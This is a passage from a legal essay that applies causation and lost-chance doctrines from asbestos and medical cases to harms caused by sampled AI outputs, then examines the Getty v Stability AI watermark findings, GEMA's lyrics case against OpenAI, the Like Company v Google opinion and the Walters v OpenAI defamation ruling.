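The court therefore required evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk. About one child in 1,000 is born with this kind of defect anyway, so the families had to show a rate above 2 in 1,000 among exposed children. None of their statistical experts put it that high.

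The hospital's more careful assistant also has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The less careful version's rate of 3 in 1,000 passes the Ninth Circuit's test, so its developer would owe full damages. A rate of 1.01 in 1,000 would fail the test. So would the rate of Provider C, the chatbot company whose carelessness raised its harm rate from 15 to 20 per 10,000.

The threshold creates odd incentives. Among a million patients, a developer whose carelessness raises the harm rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000 injures 1,000 extra people and pays nothing. At 2.1 per 1,000, it injures 1,100 extra people and pays for all 2,100 injuries. Lord Bingham's worry about employers who hire only previously exposed workers applies here too, because a high background risk protects a careless party. The more often even the best available models get a question wrong, the more harm a careless developer can add without paying.

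The court allowed that a smaller increase could be enough if the claimant had other evidence, such as a comparison of people who lacked some competing cause. A model's log can provide such evidence. Suppose the extra 0.01 harmful answers per 1,000 in the nearly equal pair are all misplaced decimal points, and the more careful version never misplaces one. Most injured patients would have received some other kind of error, and their claims would fail. But a patient whose answer contained a misplaced decimal point would have a strong claim against the developer, because the rate of that error rose from zero, even though the overall harm rate rose by only 1%.

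English judges have not rejected the doubling test altogether. Lord Phillips wrote in *Sienkiewicz* that it has no place when two agents have acted together to produce a disease, but he was more willing to use such statistics when the possible causes are alternatives and only one can have been responsible. Careless training and a high temperature may act together in a single draw. If they do, asking which of them doubled the risk overlooks that both contributed.

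### Injuries that come sooner

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argue in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000) that courts are wrong to treat $(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ as the probability of causation. The fraction counts only extra cases, but an exposure can also contribute to cases that would have happened anyway, most obviously by making them happen earlier. If a chemical makes everyone who would have developed a cancer at 70 develop it at 50, a study that counts cases up to age 80 may find no increase, even though the chemical contributed to every case.

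The same problem arises when people use a model repeatedly. Suppose each patient asks the hospital's assistant a dosing question every day for 1,000 days, and the first dangerous answer causes the injury. The less careful version injures 95% of patients in that time and the more careful one 63%. The fraction is

$$\frac{0.95-0.63}{0.95} \approx 0.34$$

so the claim would fail, although the less careful version is three times as dangerous on any given day.

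If both versions used the same random numbers each day, the patients injured by the less careful version would fall into three groups of almost equal size. With the more careful version, one group would have escaped injury for the whole 1,000 days, another would have been injured later, and the third would have been injured on the same day. Carelessness therefore made a difference to two-thirds of them, as the daily rates imply, but the difference between the two versions' injury totals counts only those who would have escaped injury. Anyone who applies the doubling test to a model has to say whether the rate is per answer or per user, and over what period.

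The totals can also hide effects that cancel out, as when a drug causes a defect in some children and prevents it in others. A study that compares rates measures only the net effect, so the fraction is just a lower bound on the probability of necessity, which may be above one half even when the fraction is not. Greenland and Robins conclude that population data can't determine this probability without knowledge of how the exposure works, and a court that dismisses every claim below the threshold is treating a lower bound as an estimate.

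I'd be wary, though, of using their objection to rescue every weak claim against a developer.

### A chance of survival that fell from 42% to 25%

A third approach changes what counts as the injury, rather than what is needed to prove that the fault caused it. In *Gregg v. Scott*, which the House of Lords decided in 2005, a doctor had told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. By the parties' agreed figures, his chance of surviving for ten years without the disease fell from 42% to 25%.

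He couldn't show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him, because his chance of a cure would still have been below one half. He argued instead that the doctor had deprived him of a chance that was valuable in itself, but he lost by three votes to two.

Lord Nicholls, in the minority, thought the ordinary rule was almost arbitrary, because a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can win compensation but one whose chance falls from 40% to zero cannot. He quoted an American judge's warning that the rule would give doctors "a blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance of survival was below 50%. Courts already compensate people for some lost chances. In 1911, an English court compensated a woman who had been wrongly denied the chance to be among the winners of a beauty contest.

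Lord Hoffmann replied that an illness is not a contest and that the course of Mr Gregg's cancer was not random. "Everything has a determinate cause, even if we do not know what it is", he wrote. He relied on *Hotson*, an earlier case in which a boy fell from a tree and the hospital was slow to find his broken hip. The trial judge put the chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint at 25%. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the lost 25%, because whether the fall had left enough blood vessels intact was a fact about the past, and the boy had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it had.

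A model's random draw tests this reasoning better than a tumour does. If the server used a seed, the draw is a fact about the past that nobody recorded, like the state of the boy's blood vessels. Under the same-number coupling, the probability of necessity is two-thirds, so the hospital's patient would recover full damages. Lord Hoffmann's determinism then leads to the doubling rule. If the server used a physical source of randomness, the draw is more like a lottery, and Lord Hoffmann's objection to compensating a lost chance no longer applies. It would be strange for compensation to depend on the kind of random number generator a hospital's supplier chose.

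### What the 42% and the 25% measured

Lord Phillips, who also voted against Mr Gregg, thought everyone had misread the statistics. The 42% came from a model of 100 patients with the same type of cancer, of all ages and probably at different stages of the disease. The 25% was Mr Gregg's own outlook at the time of the trial, after he had had chemotherapy, relapsed and then stayed well for three years, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of the nine-month delay. When a lawyer asked about that effect, Mr Gregg's own expert estimated that the delay had reduced the chance of survival from about 30% to about 10%.

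Mr Gregg was still alive at the time of the appeal, nine years after his treatment began. Each year without a relapse made it less likely that the delay would shorten his life. Lord Phillips suspected that the delay had not shortened it, but had probably caused the harsher treatment and the relapses. If so, Mr Gregg might have won on the ordinary test by suing for those injuries, but he had based his whole case on a different one.

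An investigator could easily make the same mistake with a model. Suppose the more carefully trained version gives a dangerous answer to 0.1% of all dosing questions, and the less carefully trained one does so 60% of the time after it has converted this patient's weight wrongly. Only the second figure is conditional on an earlier error. To measure the effect of careless training, the investigator has to run both versions from the same point in the same conversation. That is far easier than finding a second group of patients with a rare lymphoma, so Lord Phillips's complaint that courts can't calculate lost chances reliably is weaker for models than for medicine.

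### Massachusetts pays for the chance

In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court of Massachusetts accepted the argument that had failed in London, that a patient can be compensated for a lost chance of survival. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of stomach trouble for years before doctors found the cancer that killed him. A jury decided that his doctor had been negligent and that Matsuyama's chance of survival was 37.5% when the negligence began. It valued the full loss from his death at \$875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or \$328,125.

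The court kept the same standard of proof. A patient's family still has to show that the negligence probably reduced the patient's chance of survival, but not that it probably caused the death. The judges thought the old rule let doctors escape liability too easily when their patients were already very ill, and they noted that a doctor's negligence often makes it impossible to know what proper treatment would have achieved. They limited the decision to medical malpractice, where good statistics on survival are often available.

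To calculate an award, the court subtracts the patient's chance of survival after the negligence from the chance before it and multiplies the difference by the full damages. In terms of harm rates, the patient receives $p_1 - p_0$ of the full damages. This works well when the harm is almost certain after the negligence, as it was for Mr Matsuyama, because dividing by $p_1$ would then barely change the award.

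The formula works less well when some patients survive. On the agreed figures in *Gregg*, 75 of every 100 patients with delayed treatment would die within ten years or see the disease return, compared with 58 of every 100 treated promptly. The formula would give each of those 75 people 17% of full damages, or fewer than 13 full awards in total for 17 extra bad outcomes. A fraction of 17/75, or about 23%, would make the totals match. So would paying 17% to all 100 patients, but those who recover hardly have a claim for having nearly died.

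The formula gives injured patients far too little when the harm is rare. If careless training reduces a patient's chance of a safe answer from 99.9% to 99.7%, the lost chance is 0.2 percentage points. For an injury worth \$1 million, an injured patient would receive only \$2,000.

### What each rule would pay

The table applies the rules to both pairs of versions. It assumes a million patients, a loss of \$1 million per injury, and a court willing to treat the developer like an employer or a doctor.

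| Rule | Each injured patient, rates of 3 and 1 per 1,000 | Total | Each injured patient, rates of 1.01 and 1 per 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased risk, full damages (*Sienkiewicz*) | \$1,000,000 | \$3 billion | \$1,000,000, unless the increase is trivial | \$1.01 billion |
| Increased risk, proportionate damages (*Barker*) | \$667,000 | \$2 billion | \$9,900 | \$10 million |
| More than doubled risk (*Daubert*) | \$1,000,000 | \$3 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
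| Lost chance (*Matsuyama*) | \$2,000 | \$6 million | \$10 | \$10,000 |

Carelessness adds 2,000 injuries in the first pair and 10 in the second, so the extra harm is \$2 billion and \$10 million respectively. Only the *Barker* rule would make the developer pay those amounts. In the second pair, where the two numbers are nearly equal, full liability for increased risk would make the developer pay a hundred times the harm that its carelessness added, and the doubling rule would make it pay nothing.

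The totals under *Barker* don't depend on the choice of coupling, because the number of extra injuries is the same under every coupling. This is a considerable advantage when no experiment can show which patients were injured by the carelessness. Lord Rodger's objection about the dogs and the sheep still applies to each individual award, because careful training would either have spared a patient or not, yet everyone receives two-thirds under *Barker*. His objection about insolvency has less force here, because the missing third reflects the risk that would have remained with careful training, and no bankrupt company owes it.

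The doubling rule and *Barker* also respond differently to better evidence, and they disagree most when the investigator knows least about the answer. If a log shows that the error was a misplaced decimal point, which only the less careful version makes, both rules give the patient full damages. If the log shows that the error was giving the adult dose, which both versions do equally often, neither rule gives the patient anything.

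### When a model resembles asbestos

Even so, a court would need a reason to apply an exception that judges made for factory dust. The closest parallel involves careless advice from several systems. Suppose a man asks three chatbots over three months whether he can replace table salt with sodium bromide. All three wrongly say yes, and he poisons himself and can't tell which answer persuaded him. He can prove from the logs that each chatbot gave the advice, unlike in the DES cases, where only one company had supplied the pills. The advice works the same way whichever chatbot gives it, and no test can trace his decision to one conversation. If each answer added to his confidence, all three may have contributed to the harm, and he wouldn't need the exception.

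The exception fits a single model less well. Mrs Costello's cancer came from Greif's asbestos, from asbestos in the ordinary air or from both, and there was a fact about which, even though nobody could discover it. A dangerous answer comes from one draw by one model, and the extra risk from careless training is not a separate source that either contributed or didn't. Under the same-number coupling it resembles one, because a certain range of random numbers gives a dangerous answer only in the less careful version, but under fresh draws there is no such range. Courts created the exception for claimants who could not prove a hidden fact, and it is unclear whether a single model involves such a fact.

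It also matters why the evidence is missing. In *Fairchild*, medical science couldn't identify which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. If a patient can't say what went wrong because the provider deleted the log, a court can respond more directly by drawing an inference against the provider. The *Fairchild* exception would suit only the uncertainty that remains after an investigator has read the log and identified the error.

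### When a model resembles a late diagnosis

*Gregg* and *Matsuyama* don't fit the case of a dangerous dose well. Lord Nicholls would have allowed compensation for a lost chance only where the patient was already ill and the doctor had a duty to treat that illness. A patient who takes an overdose on the assistant's advice suffers a new injury.

An assistant that people consult about symptoms is much closer. Suppose its less carefully trained version wrongly tells people with a certain kind of lump that the lump is harmless in 3 of 1,000 samples, and the more carefully trained version does so in 1 of 1,000. One patient believes the answer and waits nine months, which reduces the chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The patient then dies. With the same random numbers, there is a two-thirds chance that careful training would have produced a better answer. If it had, there is a 23% chance that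 prompt treatment would have prevented the death. The probability that careful training would have saved this patient is therefore about 15%, assuming that the draw is unrelated to how the cancer would respond to treatment.

A court probably would not do that multiplication. Judges treat the first step as certain once its probability passes one half, then consider the second step alone. In England, the family would lose at the second step, as Mr Gregg did. If the Massachusetts rule applied, the family would recover 17% of full damages, the difference between the two chances of survival. But the Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, so a developer could argue that the rule does not cover it.

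## Getty's watermarks and GEMA's song lyrics: outputs that appeared only sometimes

The patients in the asbestos and late-diagnosis cases were undoubtedly ill, and the courts had to decide whether someone's fault had caused the harm. Two judgments from November 2025 dealt with AI outputs that appeared only sometimes. In London, the judge in Getty's case against Stability AI spent much of her judgment on whether ordinary users of Stable Diffusion had received pictures with Getty watermarks at all. In Munich, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because its chatbot reproduced song lyrics.

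### One watermark for each version

Getty displays its photographs online with a grey watermark, which it removes when a customer buys a licence. Stable Diffusion was trained on many of these watermarked photographs. The technical experts on both sides agreed that this was why the images it generated sometimes included a watermark, often a distorted one. Getty said that these images infringed its trade marks, GETTY IMAGES and ISTOCK.

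Getty had to prove that each version of the model had probably produced at least one picture with each mark for somebody in the UK. According to the High Court judgment, both sides accepted this test. The test applied to each version separately because Stability had used different training data and filters for different versions. Stability mainly argued that Getty had not proved even one such picture. It could also have argued that a few watermarks were too trivial to count, but it never pleaded that defence, so Mrs Justice Joanna Smith did not have to decide how often watermarks appeared.

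### Contrived and realistic prompts

Getty's solicitors and its expert, Professor Farid, tried to make the model produce watermarks. They prompted it with captions copied word for word from Getty's websites, captions that ChatGPT had reworded, and new sentences in the style of a Getty caption. They also used short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", such as "Vector art spaceship". Ms Varty, who chose the prompts, said she was interested only in getting watermarks and would have kept using a prompt even if it gave absurd or ugly pictures.

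The table counts the watermarked pictures that Getty relied on from its main experiments, next to what the judge decided about real users.

| Version | Watermarked pictures in Getty's experiments | At least one UK user received a Getty watermark | At least one UK user received an iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | 57 | Proved | Proved |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 38 | Proved | Not proved |
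| SD XL and 1.6 | 0 in 2,600 attempts | Not proved | Not proved |

Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the experiments a "proof of existence". They showed that some prompts produce watermarks, but not how likely a watermark is in ordinary use. Professor Farid agreed, and both experts thought that Getty's prompts probably produced watermarks more often than ordinary use would.

A user gets a watermark only by typing a suitable prompt and then having the model draw one. If $f_k$ is the share of users' prompts that are of kind $k$, and $h_k$ is the share of pictures with a watermark for that kind, the overall rate is

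$$h = \sum_k f_k h_k$$

Getty's experiments showed that $h_k$ was above zero for the prompts Getty chose, but $f_k$ depends on what people type. Suppose a pasted caption produces a watermark 20% of the time, but only one prompt in 100,000 is a pasted caption. Captions would add 2 watermarks per million pictures. If nobody pasted captions, they would add none, however high $h_k$ was.

Getty did have some evidence about $f_k$, from an AI generator that it runs for its own customers. Of 470,000 prompts, 690 shared at least five words with a Getty caption, or about 15 in every 10,000. But a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users contained only one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. Getty's own witness accepted that the two groups of users behave differently. The Stable Diffusion sample is weaker evidence about the early versions, since it came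 from people using SD XL and version 1.6 in spring 2025, but Getty had agreed to the method and chosen the dates.

The judge found no evidence that anyone outside the litigation had pasted a Getty caption into Stable Diffusion and received a watermark. She rejected the reworded captions for the same reason, since a user would have to find a caption and then rewrite it. The prompts that imitated Getty's captions followed its house style closely, including a date format unusual in Britain, and she saw no evidence that ordinary users wrote like that.

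The judge accepted the two short phrases because real people had used them. Two users had posted pictures they made with "vector art" prompts, and the pictures had iStock watermarks. Another user had asked for "Old donald trump behind bars in a jail, news photo" and received a picture with a Getty watermark. That picture came from version 1.5, which was not part of the case, but the judge used it as evidence of what people type. Getty's experiments showed how the other versions responded to the same phrase.

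The distinction also affected which watermarks she would compare with Getty's trade marks. One of Getty's clearest examples was on a picture of Barack Obama, but the picture had been generated from a copied caption. She refused to use it because there was no evidence that a realistic prompt had ever produced such a clear Getty watermark.

### A thousand random prompts

Stability started instead from ordinary prompts. It took 1,000 at random from a public collection of prompts by early users and made 4,000 requests to each of four versions (1.4, 2.1, SD XL and 1.6). None of the pictures had a watermark. Stability also tested 525 of the caption-like prompts from Getty's own generator, making about 2,100 pictures with each version. At most one of those pictures had watermarks, and the watermarks were very distorted.

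Professor Brox said the test with random prompts was an attempt to estimate a probability, though not precisely, and that a million samples would have been better. Both experts thought the collection favoured artists' prompts, so it probably understated how common watermarks were. The judge gave the test very little weight.

Stability's internal messages and users' complaints suggested much higher rates, but only for particular prompts or versions. In July 2022, before the first release, an employee wrote that watermarks appeared in architectural renders "once every 20-25 instances". At that rate, 4,000 pictures would contain 160 to 200 watermarks. In October 2022, a user told Getty that one prompt produced an iStock watermark in well over half of the pictures. In March 2023, someone at Stability wrote that a test version of SD XL was producing a watermark in every other picture.

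These figures cover different prompts and different versions, so they don't contradict each other. Averaging them into a single rate would require knowing how often people typed each kind of prompt. The judge concluded that she could not determine the probability of a watermark from any of the experiments.

### How the judge found at least one user

Getty could not trace any picture to an ordinary user in the UK. It argued that the model works the same way everywhere, so pictures from English-speaking users abroad were good evidence of what UK users would have received. Stability offered no reason to think otherwise, and the judge accepted Getty's argument.

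For versions 1.2 to 1.4, she relied on the two phrases, users' complaints, and a September 2022 email warning Stability's chief executive that "vector art" prompts very often produced iStock watermarks. She also gave weight to the concession by Stability's lawyers that watermarks from the early versions were "non-trivial" worldwide and that there were plenty of examples among a billion or more pictures.

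For version 2.1, Getty had pictures that real users had generated with simple prompts. One user had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging". Another wanted a Japanese temple garden and complained that half of the pictures had something like Getty's grey stamp, even after telling the model to leave out text. Stability conceded that users could get watermarks from this version without trying to. But nobody had found an iStock watermark from version 2.0 or 2.1, so Getty's claim about that mark failed for both versions.

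The number of pictures made the finding easier to reach. An article in evidence estimated that users had made 690 million pictures through Stability's official channels in just over a year. Nobody knew what share came from the UK, but the judge thought even a small fraction would be a very considerable number.

Getty could succeed even if watermarks were very rare, because the chance of at least one harmful output, $1-(1-p)^n$, rises with the number of pictures. If 1% of the 690 million pictures, or 6.9 million, came from the UK, and one picture in a million has a watermark, the chance that at least one UK user received a watermark is about 99.9%. At one in ten million, it is still about 50%. Stability's test of 4,000 pictures per version had almost no chance of detecting rates that low. These figures are only illustrative, since the 690 million covers several versions and pictures from the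 same prompt are not independent. But when millions of people use a model, a claimant who has to prove only one occurrence can succeed with an output far too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

### Why the later versions were different

The same arithmetic seems to help Getty with SD XL and version 1.6, because with enough users, somebody would probably have received a watermarked picture by accident. Both experts thought that no filter removes every watermarked picture from the training data. In separate experiments, Getty had produced one watermarked picture with SD XL, of the actor Donald Glover, and three with version 1.6, of a stadium in Brisbane.

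The judge declined to infer this. The pictures of Glover and the stadium had come from copied or reworded captions, or from a prompt that contained Getty's name. Getty had attributed a picture of a "steampunk musician" to SD XL, but the judge found that it came from a version still in development. It had appeared in an internal Stability chat on 4 March 2023, more than a month before the public could use SD XL. Messages in the same chat showed that staff were removing watermarked pictures from the training data, and other messages that month described the problem as a reason to delay the launch.

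She also relied on the absence of complaints. Users had posted on Reddit about watermarks from the earlier versions, but nobody had found a post about SD XL after its release or about version 1.6, even though Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord. Getty replied that people throw away a spoiled picture. The judge agreed that they usually do, but this was equally true of the earlier versions, and some of those users had complained.

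The lack of complaints is good evidence that watermarks became much rarer, but weaker evidence that they stopped altogether, and a single one would have been enough. The judge inferred that the filter must have prevented watermarks except with contrived prompts. A lack of complaints can't establish that, but it is possible. A model learns to draw a watermark by seeing it many times, so removing most copies could reduce the rate for ordinary prompts to practically zero. The judge pointed out that nobody had shown how many marked pictures remained or what effect they had.

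Her decision is easier to defend as a ruling on the burden of proof. Getty had to show that an ordinary user had probably received a watermark from these versions, and she found "not one jot of evidence" that anybody in the UK had.

### Why Stability had used the mark

A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the mark. Earlier cases about Google, eBay and Amazon had established that selling advertising keywords, hosting other people's sales or storing their goods does not count as such use. The company must take an active part in the use and control it directly or indirectly. Stability argued that its users were in control, because they wrote the prompts and the model was their tool.

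Professor Farid accepted that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control. But he contrasted Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, where a person places every pixel. With an image generator, he said, "at some point I push a button and I lose control". Users don't choose the training data either. Stability's lawyer conceded that calling the user completely in control was an overstatement.

Stability had also argued that no user wants a watermark, because it spoils the picture. The judge counted this against the company, reasoning that users who don't want watermarks or ask for them can hardly control when one appears. Stability could have removed watermarked pictures from the training data, and on its own platforms it already checked prompts and filtered some outputs before users received them. She found that Stability was the only party with meaningful control over watermarks, and that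 the watermarked pictures were its own commercial communication to customers.

Nobody chose which pictures had a watermark, since that depended on a random draw. Stability controlled how likely a watermark was, and the judge treated this as control over the watermark itself. The judge did so even when people downloaded a model from Stability and ran it on their own computers, although Stability then had less control over the result.

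Her reasoning would not make a developer responsible for everything its model generates. She distinguished pictures that a user deliberately seeks, such as pornography or violent images, from a watermark that appears "unprompted and apparently randomly". A user who writes a prompt to get the forbidden output plays a much larger part in producing it.

Stability's responsibility also depended on how a user accessed the model. Academic researchers had published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on their own web pages, and the judge found that Stability was not liable for that release. It was responsible only for pictures that users made through its Developer Platform or, for version 1.4, its DreamStudio website. If one person used the researchers' copy and another used the Developer Platform, the same version, prompt and seed could give both the same watermark, but Stability would be responsible only for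 the second person's picture.

The main question in the asbestos cases, whether the harm would have happened anyway, hardly arose. Trade mark infringement doesn't require carelessness, so Getty didn't have to compare Stability's training with more careful training. The comparison would also have been easy for a model that had never seen a Getty watermark. If such a model would never draw one, its harm rate is zero, and the probability of necessity is 1 under every coupling. A model trained with an imperfect filter would be harder to assess, because it might still draw a few.

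### A number that nobody knows

The judge wrote that she could not begin to identify how many times users had received watermarks. The number of infringements is even harder to establish, because not every watermark infringes. The model generates each watermark anew, so some are almost perfect and others are only smudges. She held that a smudge is unlikely to support a claim, and that the court has to look at each picture and its watermark. The iStock watermarks she examined were identical to the trade mark. Getty conceded that it could not claim this of a blurred watermark on an alien landscape.

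To count the infringements, a court would need to know how many pictures UK users had made with each version through Stability's channels, what share had a watermark, and how many of those watermarks were clear enough to infringe. None of these numbers was in evidence.

Stability held better evidence in the more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had made. In June 2024, its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be extremely expensive. Getty decided not to ask for them. The judge held that Getty could not then complain about the lack of real-life evidence, and noted that it could have taken a sample.

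At the same speed, a sample of 100,000 pictures would have taken only about 12 minutes to transfer. A program could then have looked for likely watermarks, and people could have checked the results. For DreamStudio users, this would have avoided the argument about whether the prompts were realistic, because every picture in the archive came from something a user had typed.

### What went to appeal

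After the trial, Stability asked for permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, arguing in part that the evidence did not support any finding about UK users. The judge refused in a December ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She saw no prospect that an appeal would overturn findings she had based on a detailed review of the evidence and on Stability's own concessions. By then, all the relevant versions had been retired. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes Getty's success as narrow and confined to historic versions.

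The judge rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs under UK copyright law, but she allowed Getty to appeal on that claim (Popple and Acton, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal that week. No ruling seems to have followed by early December.

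The appeal can't settle how often Stable Diffusion draws watermarks or whether its pictures infringe copyright. Getty originally also claimed that the model's outputs copied its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

### Song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA in its case against OpenAI. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA had used simple prompts to ask for the words of a song, and OpenAI's models had reproduced large parts of the lyrics.

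GEMA's test prompts were close to what an ordinary user would type, and nobody seriously disputed that they were realistic. Someone who wants a song's lyrics will ask for them, whereas few people who want a picture will paste in a long Getty caption about a state visit.

OpenAI objected that its models do not always give identical responses, but the court rejected this. Copyright law forbids unauthorised copying, and a response that reproduces the lyrics is a copy even if the next response would have been different. GEMA therefore did not need to show that the lyrics appeared every time, or at some minimum rate.

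The Munich court also held that the models contained the lyrics. It compared the songs with the outputs and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. In its view, the models' parameters had fixed the lyrics in a form that a simple prompt could bring out again, and this was already a reproduction. The outputs were therefore both infringements themselves and evidence of an earlier infringement inside the model.

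Random variation matters even less to that earlier infringement. If the lyrics are in the network, they are there before anyone draws a sample, whether or not a given answer includes them. One output with a long, accurate passage can show that they are there. It might be equally good evidence if it came from a contrived prompt, provided the prompt did not supply the lyrics. In the London case, by contrast, Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its photographs, but argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have involved unlawful copying.

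OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because the models write nothing until someone enters a prompt. The Munich court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data and had designed and operated the models, and the prompts were so simple that the models determined most of the output. The London court also relied on the developer's control of the training, but in that case the user had not asked for the watermark. The user in Munich had asked for the lyrics, and OpenAI was still responsible because the request didn't supply the words.

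That leaves open what would happen if a user contributed much more to the output. For example, a user might type in the first verse, reject twenty wrong answers and correct the model line by line until it produces the second verse. The final text would then be weaker evidence that the model had memorised the song.

The judgment in OpenAI's case was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report in a German music magazine. The same Munich court had just ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". That judgment was not final either, and the court had yet to settle damages.

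### News articles in Gemini's answers

The European Union's highest court is considering a related question in *Like Company v Google*. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google's Gemini chatbot answered questions about the news by finding press articles online and summarising them. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant pages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them. The text can therefore come from the retrieved page rather than from what the model memorised in training.

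On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court before it decides, delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026). He accepts that Gemini has presumably used the publisher's articles to answer questions, but finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained its models on them. He therefore regards the questions about training as hypothetical, although he discusses them at length.

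Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports that the Advocate General would apply the special right that EU law gives press publishers to this use of articles. That would not make every answer unlawful, and anyone may still repeat facts. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways, EU court adviser*, describes two possible infringements: giving an answer that lets the reader skip the article, and bypassing a paywall to collect the text.

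Random sampling affects only the first of these. If asked the same question twice, Gemini might follow an article's wording closely in one answer and give the bare facts in its own words in the other. One answer could infringe and the other might not, so somebody would have to keep the actual text, as with the watermarks. But if a program has copied an article from behind a paywall, it did so before the model generated any text, so the copying happened regardless of what the answer says.

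An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026.

### Forbidden outputs and excessive risks

Trade mark and copyright law can prohibit an individual output. Infringement is complete once one clear watermark or copied lyric reaches a user, however many harmless outputs the model also produces. Rarity is therefore a poor defence unless the law excuses trivial infringements and the defendant relies on that rule. Stability's failure to plead such a defence was very important because only that defence could have made liability itself depend on the rate of watermarks.

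A single bad output, however, can't show that a developer trained its model carelessly. In the hospital example, one dangerous dose is enough to injure a patient, but the more carefully trained version sometimes gives one too. A developer accused of carelessness can therefore cite a low rate of harmful outputs in its defence.

The two kinds of claim call for different experiments. To prove that a forbidden output can occur, an investigator can search for the prompts most likely to produce it, then show that ordinary users type something similar. Getty searched well for such prompts in the early versions, but showed that users type something similar for only two phrases. To prove carelessness, the investigator has to give both versions the same realistic mix of prompts, because prompts chosen to make the less careful version fail would exaggerate the difference.

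A rule that one occurrence is enough also treats very different models alike. A generator that draws a watermark in half of its pictures and one that does so once in ten million can both infringe, and with enough users both probably will. A court has to account for the difference later, when it decides how much the developer should pay or what it must change. Compensation for lost licence fees, for example, would depend on how many people had received usable copies. A single answer from Gemini might infringe a publisher's right, but the publisher's loss of income depends on how many readers skip the article because of such answers.

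## False statements about real people that only some users see

A judge can compare a watermark or a lyric with the original, but when the output is a false accusation against a real person, the court also has to know who read it. Defamation, the legal claim for harm to a person's reputation, requires publication, meaning that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. If a man asks a chatbot about himself and it falsely says he is a criminal, his reputation has not yet been harmed, because nobody else has read the statement.

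### One journalist and an invented embezzlement

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes a false summary that ChatGPT gave the journalist Frederick Riehl in May 2023. Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then entered a link to the document, and ChatGPT responded that it had no internet connection and could not read it. He tried several more times, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary that falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer and chief financial officer.

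Riehl was less likely than almost any other reader to believe the accusation because he sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the complaint and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Within an hour and a half, he established that it was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, it ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

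A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. One ground for the court's decision was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the statement that way.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He had to show at least negligence, but he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He also did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, he had to show "actual malice" as well, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

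Walters admitted under questioning that the answer had done him no harm. The law sometimes presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before it allows punitive damages.

Inforrm, a media law blog, considers the outcome hard to dispute on these facts, but the facts are unusual. If a stranger had read the same sentence without seeing any message about the unreadable link, the reasoning about its meaning would have been much weaker.

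### Does a warning excuse the error?

The warnings helped OpenAI both as evidence of how a reasonable reader would take the answer and as evidence that the company had been careful. OpenAI had displayed the sentence "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" below the box where users type. Riehl had also received specific warnings that ChatGPT could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed its suit.

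The general warning under the text box is weak evidence about meaning. Suppose 2 in 100 of a chatbot's statements about people are false. A reader who fully believes the warning should still think that a given statement is about 98% likely to be true, and so will probably believe the accusation. The specific messages support the Georgia decision far better, because a summary of a document that the model could not open is almost certain to be invented.

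OpenAI had made a broader argument earlier in the case. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that its outputs can never really count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". But a reader sees only the one sentence that was sampled, and it can read exactly like a newspaper report.

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it may not be true. Walters argued that libel law would be very different if enough disclaimers defeated a claim. AEI, a Washington think tank, sees a benefit in the ruling because it encourages companies to disclose their products' weaknesses. But a company can add a warning without making its model any more accurate.

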